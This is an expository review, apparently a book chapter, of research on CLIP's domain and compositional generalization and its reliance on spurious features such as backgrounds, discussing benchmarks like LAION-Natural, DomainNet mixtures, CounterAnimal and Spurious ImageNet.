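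They acknowledged the gap. Testing CLIP on a style absent from its training data would require removing every sketch from that data, and so a classifier that could find every sketch. They doubted that anyone could say exactly what such a classifier should look for, such as whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as a sketch.

### Separating photographs from renditions

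A year later, members of the same group built a classifier anyway. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways training data can spoil a test. The data can contain copies or near-copies of particular test images, which is sample contamination, or other images of the same kind, such as sketches when the test consists of sketches, which is domain contamination. The 2023 pruning had dealt with sample contamination but left most of the domain contamination.

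They used texture to decide what counts as a sketch. An image that keeps fine texture, such as fur or wood grain, is natural, even if someone has edited it or added text. An image with flat or simplified texture is a rendition, a category that includes sketches, paintings, clip art and most graphics. A third label, "ambiguous", covers mixtures and images that fit neither description, including tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back. One annotator labelled 19,000 LAION images this way, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93%.

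The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and set them to accept an image only when very confident, so that 98% of the images accepted in a validation sample were correctly classified. At this setting, the classifiers missed more than half of the photographs. Applied to LAION-200M, they produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions, leaving out about 127 million images. On a separate sample, the photograph classifier was right 95% of the time, so LAION-Natural probably still contains a few renditions. Any that remain would make CLIP perform slightly better on renditions than if it had been trained only on photographs.

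The classifiers also showed that the earlier pruning had changed little. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions. In the set pruned for all six tests, the share was still at least 6.4%, or more than 11 million images. In ImageNet's training set, it is at least 0.4%. The 2023 comparison had therefore equalized the distance to the nearest match, but the pruned LAION set still had far more renditions than ImageNet.

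The test sets turned out to be mixed as well. ImageNet-R contains some photographs, for instance, so the researchers cleaned the tests with the same classifiers. They added test images from DomainNet, a collection that shows 345 kinds of object as photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The average accuracies on the cleaned tests, in percent, were:

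| Training set | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |

CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it is trained without them. Its accuracy on photographs stays about the same or rises slightly, so the drop isn't due to the photographs-only model being worse overall. All four training sets are the same size, so the quantity of data can't explain the drop either. The photographs-only model scored 21.98% on the rendition tests before they were cleaned, which suggests that stray photographs in those tests had raised its score.

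Effective robustness follows the same pattern. On the photographs of ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on ordinary LAION. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, their results fell most of the way back to the trend for ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, and for these two test sets the drawings in that distribution matter most.

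### Is the generalization an illusion?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. The evidence mostly supports them on generalizing from photographs to renditions. Nearly every photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so a model can classify the photographs by either shape or texture. A line drawing has the shape without the fur. Because the researchers sorted images by texture, they removed the images that show one feature without the other. Adding more photographs then gave the model little information about which feature to use. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that extra photographs are not enough to stop models from relying on shortcuts such as texture.

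Still, 17.81% is well above chance. The rendition tests have between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so guessing would score 0.5% or less, and a model that relied only on textures such as fur and wood grain should do very badly on doodles. Something in the photographs led the model to use shape, or at least outlines and parts, and not texture alone. This doesn't show that web-scale variety helped, though, because older models also score well above chance. A ResNet-101 trained only on ImageNet scores 27.6% on ImageNet-Sketch and 39.8% on ImageNet-R, according to the 2023 paper.

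A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the word "illusion". Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from photograph collections of different sizes and gradually added renditions to each. Models that began with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. So CLIP had learned features from the photographs that were useful for renditions, even though training on photographs alone did not get it to use them well. The random LAION sample also suggests that a collection doesn't need many renditions if it has enough photographs. It contained between 4.5 and 8 million clear renditions, plus many ambiguous images, and did almost as well as the set with 13 million. Still, adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy more than adding a far larger number of photographs.

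Two of the possible effects of diversity combined here, and neither did much alone. The renditions eliminated rules that work only on photographs, and the photographs made it easier to find a good rule among those that were left.

The two studies also seem less contradictory than the later one suggests. Deleting the 8.3 million images most like ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test by 5.4 points, while training without any clear renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. So CLIP needs renditions in its training data, but they don't have to match the test closely. Recognizing a sketch after training on rather different sketches is a real, if modest, kind of generalization, and calling it an illusion goes too far. Neither study tested whether training on several styles helps CLIP recognize a style missing from the data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional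 Generalization?* reports that it does.

Some details of the experiment could exaggerate the effect of style. The researchers did not control which objects appear in each set. If some objects appear on the web mainly as drawings, removing renditions also removes most of what CLIP could learn about those objects, and part of the accuracy lost on DomainNet's doodles and clip art would come from missing objects. The stable accuracy on photographs doesn't exclude this, because such objects may be rare in the photograph tests too. LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, and a photograph with a drawing in it might be particularly good at helping CLIP connect the two styles. This omission is less of a concern because adding clear renditions restored the lost accuracy without any ambiguous images.

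The results may not hold at larger scales. The largest run used 57 million images, against 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP and billions for some later models, and every run used the same fairly small architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues answer that the accuracy penalty for training only on photographs did not shrink as the data grew. They divided the accuracy of each photographs-only model by that of a model trained on equally many random LAION images. For most rendition tests, the ratio stayed near 0.4 from 4 million images to 57 million, a fourteenfold increase. OpenAI's CLIP used about seven times as many images as the largest run, so the extrapolation to its size is fairly short.

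Applying the 0.4 ratio to the largest models is riskier. EVA-CLIP-18B scores 95.7% on ImageNet-R, so the ratio would give about 38% for a version trained without drawings. The ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet already scores slightly higher than that, despite its lower ordinary accuracy. It would be strange if a model trained on a huge collection of photographs did worse on renditions than the ResNet, so the ratio probably rises for the largest models. A rise would not by itself mean that photographs had started to produce effective robustness. Nobody in this dispute has trained a very large model on photographs alone, so the claim that more photographs will never close the gap rests on small models.

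*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) provides some indirect support for the sceptical view, though it is weak. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets less similar to ImageNet, which the paper treats as consistent with domain contamination. But fitting CLIP to ImageNet's labels can reduce its robustness whatever its pretraining data contained.

None of this explains CLIP's robustness on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs, and removing renditions from the training data did not reduce it. In the 2023 study, deleting the 266,000 images closest to ObjectNet lowered accuracy on it only from 44.0% to 43.7%. But that deletion has the same weakness as the one for sketches, because photographs of other objects in odd places and at odd angles stayed in the data.

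## CLIP trained on controlled mixtures of photographs, sketches and clip art

Training on LAION-Natural showed how CLIP handles drawings after seeing almost only photographs. Web data contains many styles, so a fairer test of diversity removes one style and keeps the rest. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues ran that test and distinguished two abilities. Domain generalization means succeeding in a domain absent from the training data, where a domain is a group of images that share a style or source, such as photographs or sketches. Compositional generalization means succeeding on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, but on sketches of cats only, would have to recognize a sketch of a dog.

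### Four training mixtures

Most of the photographs came from ImageNet-Captions. The rest of the images came from DomainNet, which has the same 345 classes in six styles (its doodles form a domain named "quickdraw"). The researchers set aside 15 classes for testing, including banana, lion, saxophone and traffic light. With sketches as the test domain, the four mixtures were:

| Mixture | Photographs | Other four styles | Sketches |
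|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | All classes | None | None |
| Other styles added | All classes | All classes | None |
| Some sketches added | All classes | None | 330 classes |
| Both added | All classes | All classes | 330 classes |

Every model then labelled the same sketches of the 15 test classes, choosing among all 345 names. None of the mixtures deliberately included a sketch of a lion, so a model that recognizes one must be relying on other kinds of image. The mixtures were similar in size, so adding a style meant using fewer other images. Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the other four styles as the test domain.

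DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers generated them from templates. About half of the captions named the style, as in "a sketch of a lion", and half used a neutral word such as "image".

### What the other styles added

Accuracies are percentages averaged over three training runs. The last row shows a comparison model that also trained on images of the 15 test classes in the tested style.

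| Training mixture | Sketch | Clip art | Painting | Infographic | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Other styles added | 30.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Tested style added for 330 classes | 19.2 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Both added | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| Both added, with the test classes | 44.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 18.8 | 51.5 |

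Accuracy on sketches rose from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the training data contained no sketches from DomainNet. Part of the reason may be that the other styles ruled out some bad rules, such as classifying by texture alone. But a rule that uses shape in every style except sketches would also fit the training data. The network did not simply learn that rule, so training on several styles must also have favoured features that carry over to a new style.

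The gain depends on which styles are added. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings improved recognition of sketches the most, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches were the most useful addition for recognizing clip art. Adding other styles did not improve recognition of paintings, perhaps because many paintings are about as detailed as photographs.

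The comparison model, which was trained with direct examples, scored 44.3% on sketches. The other styles closed only a little over two fifths of the gap between 19.5% and that score. Kempf and colleagues also added sketches of the test classes gradually. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added, with no point at which a few sketches made the rest unnecessary, and it reached the top score only when all of them were included.

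Adding other styles lowered accuracy on sketches when the training data already included sketches of every class. A model trained only on photographs and sketches of all 345 classes scored 50.3% on the test sketches, six points more than the comparison model, which was also trained on other styles. Those styles probably took the place of sketches in a training set of fixed size.

It's also unclear how much the other styles would help a larger model. Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with two bigger web collections, CC3M and CC12M, in place of ImageNet-Captions. The gain on sketches shrank from about 12 points to 3.6 and 2.9, respectively. But CC12M already contains many drawings, and the "photographs only" model trained on it scored 48.3% without the added styles. DomainNet's images also made up a smaller share of these larger training sets. Adding styles to LAION-Natural would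 be a cleaner test, which Kempf and colleagues suggest but lacked the computing power to run.

### The shortcut that extra sketches created

Adding sketches of 330 classes to the varied mixture lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches of the other 15 classes from 30.1% to 28.1%. This drop is not much larger than the variation between training runs, but it is puzzling that the added sketches didn't improve accuracy, as they should have. The harm is clearer in ordinary classifiers trained on the same images with class labels, whose accuracy fell from 27.4% to 22.2%.

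Kempf and colleagues proposed that the model learns a shortcut: a sketch always shows one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. Written as a rule, this is

*f′*(*x*) = the best match among all 345 classes, if *x* is not a sketch; the best match among the 330 classes, if *x* is a sketch

This grue-like alternative is wrong on every test image, because all the test images are sketches of the other 15 classes. Training on the added data also slightly favors this rule, whereas Goodman's gemmologist gains nothing by preferring "grue" to "green". Captions about lions appear in CLIP's training batches but never belong to a sketch, so moving sketches away from the word "lion" slightly reduces the contrastive loss.

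To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 options. Accuracy on the test sketches rose to 36.9%, even though neither set of training sketches showed the test classes. In the mixture without other styles, the same replacement raised accuracy from 19.2% to 27.1%.

These results show that sketches of other objects teach CLIP something useful about sketches, which the original test had hidden. They don't show that the network avoided the shortcut. The new data also fits the rule that a sketch shows one of the classes that appeared as sketches, but the test offered none of those classes as answers, so following the rule couldn't cause a mistake. Someone using CLIP in practice can't count on those classes being absent, because the people who train it don't know which labels users will later ask it to choose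 among.

The replacement sketches also came from a different collection and covered a different range of classes, which could explain some of the improvement. In a follow-up experiment that avoids most of this problem, the researchers kept the new sketches in the training data and gradually removed the sketches of classes that were among the options. Accuracy rose as they removed more, with two exceptions. Ordinary classifiers improved by 7.9 points after the replacement, so the shortcut isn't unique to training on captions.

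With CC12M as the base, adding sketches of the 330 classes did not hurt the model, which scored 51.7% with them and 51.2% without. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the sketches already in CC12M. If some of those show lions or bananas, they are direct counterexamples to the shortcut.

### Why doodles failed

The results on quickdraw are the worst in the study. The model trained on all styles recognized 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles were in its training data, but only 1.7% of doodles from the 15 test classes. Since it could recognize half of the doodles in the first group, the crudeness of the drawings can't be the whole explanation for its low score on the test classes.

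Kempf and colleagues first considered the captions, half of which named the style, so CLIP could match doodles to the word "doodle" and keep them apart from other images. When they trained CLIP with only neutral captions, its encodings of doodles were closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the test classes fell to 0.7%.

They then examined how the image encoder produces its final encoding. For each class in each style, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the score for the correct class. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most, forming a network called a circuit. They then compared circuits for the same class across styles, such as doodles of dogs and paintings of dogs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, doodles averaged 0.218 with the other styles, while the other styles averaged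 0.268. Doodles also shared fewer important neurons with other images.

On this account, CLIP processes doodles largely separately. This works for classes with doodles in the training data, but the model can't use what it learned about lions from photographs to recognize a doodle of one. The account is plausible, and it fits the result for infographics, which had the second-lowest similarity and the second-lowest accuracy. But the evidence is a correlation across six styles, and the difference in similarity is modest. Nobody made the network share more neurons and checked whether accuracy improved.

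The shortcut from the sketch experiment probably contributes too. Ordinary classifiers trained on every style except doodles recognized 10.1% of the test doodles. After training on doodles of the other 330 classes, they recognized 0.7%. The test doodles were the same, so a difference in their appearance can't explain the drop. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could use a separate circuit for doodles to implement the rule that a doodle must show one of the 330 classes.

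### More images or more combinations

If missing combinations cause these failures, adding new combinations should help more than adding images of existing ones. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* with simple images that vary in two labelled properties, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each property has *n* possible values, which gives *n*² combinations, and each value appears in *k* of them during training. With three colours and three digits, *k* = 2 means the network trains on six combinations and is tested on the remaining three.

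In that setting, accuracy on coloured digits was almost perfect for combinations in the training data but fell by about 78 points, to about 22%, on new ones. Guessing would give 33%, so something must have steered the network away from the correct digit. A rule like the one for sketches would do this. If red images in training showed only ones and twos, the network would label a red three as a one or a two.

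The researchers next used *k* = 1, so that each digit had a single colour, and increased the number of training images fourfold. Accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 points on new combinations. It's hard to see how this could have gone otherwise, because colour alone is enough to label every training image correctly, however many there are. The results for larger *k* are more informative. As the share of combinations in the training data rose, the networks went through three phases:

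| Share of combinations in training | What the network learned | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Features that identify each property poorly | About chance |
| 25–75% | Features that identify each property, but do not combine simply | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Features that combine by addition | Over 90% on most datasets |

In the last phase, the encoding of a red square is close to the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". This makes new combinations easy to handle. Subtracting the encoding of a red circle from that of a blue circle and adding that of a red square gives approximately the encoding of a blue square, even if the data contained no blue squares. Uselis and colleagues prove that when encodings are exact sums of feature vectors, and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify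 all the others perfectly.

However, the theorem assumes that a network already has such features, and in the experiments networks developed them only after training on most of the combinations. Pretraining might supply these features. Using encodings from CLIP and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, with two combinations per value, Uselis and colleagues got over 90% accuracy on some properties, but no model was perfect. CLIP did better on colour and DINOv2 on shape. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) also finds that CLIP and SigLIP have partly additive features, and that models with more additive features do better on new combinations.

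Models that generate images show a similar pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, to draw simple objects on request. One set of models had to combine four shapes with eight colours. They fixed the total number of training images and varied how many of the 32 combinations those images covered. Models trained on more combinations were more accurate on the ones left out, even though they had fewer images of each combination. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. In a related experiment with about 15,000 images, models got around 40% of new combinations right when each shape had appeared in two colours, and all of them when each shape had appeared in at least six.

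Covering more combinations in training did not help when the models had to draw a given number of a given shape. Shape accuracy was 10.0% with three quarters of the combinations in training. This may be partly a measurement problem, because the models often drew objects that touched, and the scoring program counted these as one.

Covering combinations of attributes in training also did little to help models produce values outside the training range. Models trained to draw circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw one with a radius of 24 but failed at 27 and above, and increasing the data from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. When a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together was asked for a position outside the range, its shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, even though it had seen the shapes in training.

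An experiment with arrows is the clearest example of underdetermination in the study. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on arrows at every angle from 45° to 315°, changing only the random seed. All ten drew the training angles correctly. On the angles left out of training, four had an average error below 2°, while three made errors of more than 30° near 0°, the angle farthest from the training data. The models had learned different rules from the same data and design, and it was impossible to tell from the training results which had learned the better one.

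Variety of combinations is an important influence on which rule a network learns, but architecture matters too. Feeding the requested size into the diffusion model through a linear layer gave 51.5% accuracy on sizes outside the range, compared with 7.1% and 9.9% for two standard alternatives. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models and report that a design with built-in separation between properties improved accuracy on new combinations by 23.43% over their baselines.

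### Combinations in CLIP's web data

No web collection comes close to covering three quarters of all combinations. Uselis and colleagues found that even LAION-400M, with 400 million image-text pairs, rarely or never combines many ordinary adjectives and nouns, such as "melted" and "apple". If CLIP needed the coverage that small networks need, it would fail on many everyday pictures.

Diverse pretraining data mostly doesn't stop models from relying on spurious features. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on photographs whose objects had all appeared in its pretraining data, but never all together. When CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption, it did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. The researchers could predict its success from the geometric mean of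 the objects' individual frequencies. Two objects that appear 100 and 10,000 times have a geometric mean of 1,000, so a rare object lowers the prediction a lot even when the other is common.

This test is fairly lenient. CLIP succeeded if the right photograph was among its first ten choices, and recognizing one distinctive object may be enough for that. A photograph of five objects also counted as new if no training image contained all five, even if every pair had appeared together in one.

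Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a clearer weakness. They measured how strongly two words go together in LAION-400M's captions by

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that both words occur in a caption. PMI, short for pointwise mutual information, is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and negative if they do so less often. It therefore separates rare pairs from pairs of rare words. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images that each showed an ImageNet object with a companion, then asked CLIP to name the object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, a relative drop of about 30%. Larger models barely helped, with the gap falling from 14.8 points in the smallest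 to 13.4 in the largest.

An image generator may draw unusual pairs less well, which would exaggerate the gap. To check the effect on real photographs, Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of companion objects onto ImageNet images and found a gap of 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on these edited images reduced this gap to 1 point but barely changed the results on the generated images. CLIP apparently learned from the extra combinations to handle pasted objects, but not unusual pairs in general.

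The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. CLIP can recognize objects in combinations missing from its training data, which is why it did well in the search task, but it names an object less reliably when that object is unlikely in its surroundings.

Matching properties to the right objects, known as binding, is harder. Given the caption "a red cube and a blue ball", a model must tell which colour belongs to which object. Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP on synthetic images in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, and accuracy fell steadily as more of the bindings were new. They also found a spurious feature in ARO VG-A, a popular benchmark where a model must choose between a correct caption and one with the properties swapped. Correct captions contained bindings found in COCO, a common training set, 79.8% of the time, compared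 with 41.8% for swapped captions. A model can therefore score well by picking the more familiar caption without checking it against the picture. Only 1.2% of the benchmark's examples consist entirely of bindings that COCO lacks.

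## Image-text models shown animals and cars in unusual surroundings

Models trained on web data can use familiar backgrounds as shortcuts, as well as familiar captions. Polar bears usually appear on snow, so a model can use the snow to recognize the bear. ImageNet's shifted test sets may not reveal when CLIP does this, because their creators mostly had the weaknesses of ImageNet models in mind.

### CounterAnimal

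Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test around backgrounds that mislead CLIP. For each of a set of animals that are ImageNet classes, they downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed mislabelled and unclear pictures, then labelled each background as snow, grass, water, sky or one of ten other kinds.

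A small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified the photographs zero-shot, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers kept an animal only if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy supplied the "easy" photographs of that animal, and the one with the lowest supplied the "hard" photographs. The finished test, CounterAnimal, has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The same model's accuracies on some of them, in percent, were:

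| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62 | Grass | 70.91 |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63 | Earth | 68.87 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76 | Tree | 41.84 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92 | Human hand | 17.02 |
| Water snake | Water | 68.87 | Ground | 1.23 |

The background may not explain all of these drops. A vulture against the sky is probably flying, and one in a tree is perched, so the bird's shape changes too.

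Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hard backgrounds were rare in web data. They searched LAION-5B for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches, leaving out cartoons and unclear pictures. For polar bears, 17 pictures showed snow and one showed grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. CounterAnimal is therefore mostly an in-support shift, in which the hard backgrounds are rarer in web data but not absent. CLIP came to depend partly on snow even though the web has some pictures of polar bears on grass.

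Water snakes don't fit this explanation. The search found 34 in water and 29 on the ground, yet accuracy fell from 69% to 1%. The name may be the cause, because CLIP compares the picture with a caption that contains the word "water". Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found related problems when they split CLIP's image encodings into thousands of simpler components. Hundreds of these influenced CLIP's answers in unexpected ways, often because of compound nouns or words with several meanings. Larger models had such problems too.

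### More data, better data and larger models

Wang and colleagues then tested many other CLIP models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped from easy to hard photographs. In the model names, L means a larger network than B, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into.

| Model | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | OpenAI's data | DataComp-1B | DFN-2B |
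|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 30.18 | 24.20 | 23.51 | 22.22 | not tested |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.94 | 20.00 | 16.52 | 16.12 | 14.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.59 | 15.96 | 15.10 | 9.39 | 10.22 |

LAION-2B has about five times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M, but training on it reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. The 6-point improvement for ViT-B/32 is misleading, because the photographs were chosen using the LAION-400M version of that model, which inflates that version's drop. If this selection also biases the test against other models trained on LAION-400M, the smaller improvements may be exaggerated too.

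Curation helped more. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are sets of web data filtered to keep pairs whose images and captions match well. DataComp-1B is smaller than LAION-2B, but models trained on it had drops that were 3.9 points smaller for ViT-B/16 and 6.6 points smaller for ViT-L/14.

Larger networks also lost less accuracy. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. The drop should shrink somewhat as accuracy approaches 100%, but Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they measured effective robustness instead.

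### When a CLIP model picks the photographs

On CounterAnimal, the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet dropped by 10.0 points, half as much as that of the same architecture trained on LAION-2B. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to these spurious features.

The test may be unfair to CLIP models, because the photographs were included because a CLIP model failed on them. Other CLIP models are likely to share that model's weaknesses, while ImageNet models may not. ImageNet-A has the same problem, except that its photographs were included because an ImageNet model failed on them.

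Wang and colleagues reply that the tilt is deliberate, since they wanted to find CLIP's own spurious features. They also rebuilt the test with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 choosing the easy and hard backgrounds, and named this version CounterAnimal-I. The drops, in percentage points, were:

| Model | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.00 | 16.53 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 15.96 | 15.75 |
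| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 15.10 | 14.12 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.37 | 27.74 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 9.99 | 18.42 |

When the photographs are selected using an ImageNet model, the ImageNet models look worse. The researchers reasonably take this reversal as a sign that the two kinds of model learn different spurious features. But it also supports the objection that the ranking depends on which model was used to select the photographs, so neither set of photographs shows which kind of model is more robust in general.

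However, the two larger CLIP models in the table lost about 15 points whether or not CLIP was used to select the test data, so their dependence on backgrounds isn't an artefact of that selection. The size of the drop is still unrepresentative, because both versions of the test include only animals for which some model's accuracy varied with the background.

The selection of photographs also partly reflects quirks of one model and one caption. A CLIP ViT-B/16 recognized beavers more often on their supposedly hard background (85% accuracy) than on the other (76%). Averaging 80 caption templates instead of using one reduced the accuracy drop for the model used to select the photographs from 30.2 points to 23.5.

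### Whether the training objective protects CLIP

These results bear on Xue and colleagues' argument that CLIP's contrastive objective favors the animal over the ground. Wang and colleagues analysed a similar cow problem but let the ground send a stronger signal. Let μ be the strength of that signal relative to the animal's, and σ² the variance in the animal's appearance. If every cow in training stands on grass, and the ground itself varies very little, the share of cows on sand that the model gets wrong is at least about

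1 − Φ[(σ² + 2 − 2μ) / (σ(1 + σ²))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ² = 1 and μ = 1, this gives the same 31% as Xue and colleagues' analysis. The error rises to 50% at μ = 1.5 and 69% at μ = 2. The objective may still give the animal some extra weight, but a background that fills most of the picture can outweigh it.

Wang and colleagues also tested the objective by fine-tuning CLIP on pictures in which each class of object had its own background colour 80% of the time. Training with captions made the model no more robust than ordinary training with class labels did, even when the captions named the colour. This is weak evidence against Xue and colleagues' suggestion that detailed captions help, because captions might have a different effect during pretraining.

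### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

An earlier study, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), suggests that larger datasets help more. The researchers looked for objects that lead ImageNet models to predict a class that isn't in the image. They split one model's internal features for each class into components, generated pictures that strongly activated each component, and checked by eye whether it showed the class or something else. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For instance, bird feeders led models to predict "hummingbird", and graffiti led them to predict "freight car".

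Their test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 pictures for each of 100 such features, all showing the feature without the class. The score is the probability that a model rates a picture of the class, such as a hummingbird, above a picture of only the feature, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Architecture | Training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
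| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained as CLIP | LAION-2B | 0.879 |
| ViT-L/14, trained as CLIP | LAION-2B | 0.912 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, closed almost half of the gap to a perfect score for ViT-B and slightly more than half for ConvNeXt-L. Neuhaus and colleagues had expected some improvement because a few of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags, are classes in ImageNet-21k. Training a model to label feeders as feeders directly penalizes labeling them "hummingbird". The more diverse data ruled out some spurious features as cues but not all, and models still made many mistakes on flagpoles and bookshops.

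LAION-2B is far larger than ImageNet-21k, but models pretrained on it scored no better, possibly because web captions don't reliably mention the feeder in a picture of a hummingbird. The LAION models in the table reach about 88% on ImageNet, so they had probably trained on its labels after pretraining, which would confound the comparison. Such training can bring back ImageNet's shortcuts. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 after training on ImageNet-21k alone and 0.910 after further training on ImageNet. Dreyer and colleagues likewise found that CLIP relies less on a dataset's spurious features when it classifies by text than when researchers train a new final layer on that dataset.

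Spurious ImageNet also has a selection problem, the reverse of CounterAnimal's. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a picture only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers misclassified it, which probably makes models trained only on ImageNet look worse than other models.

### A survey of 194 models

The largest comparison is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), which reports zero-shot results for 194 public image-text models. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their training sets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

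Two of the benchmarks test whether models rely on spurious features. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the model must say whether the person has blond hair. Few of the blond people are men, so gender is the spurious feature. Researchers also fine-tune models on CelebA, but these models were not fine-tuned on it. In UrbanCars, the model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. The car pictures were pasted onto city or country backgrounds, and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, was added. The background and the second object are both spurious features.

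For both benchmarks, Sarridis and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious features a model handles worst. CelebA has four combinations and UrbanCars has eight. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how models rank on two measures and range from −1 to 1:

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
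|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to be more accurate on ImageNet, but model size has almost no relationship with the UrbanCars results. Data size still predicts those results, though somewhat less well than it predicts ImageNet accuracy.

Large models often have better data and designs too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. Making the network larger raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars.

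The UrbanCars figure is too noisy to show that increasing model size does harm. The larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons and worse in 13. In one series trained on LAION-2B, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as the models grew. The comparisons also overlap, since they come from only 11 series of models.

Some of this noise may come from having only two possible answers. A model that slightly favors country cars overall will mislabel many city cars, and its worst-group accuracy can fall sharply even if it relies on the background no more than other models do. Caption wording also affects the results. With 80 caption templates, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation with data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

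### Curated data on UrbanCars

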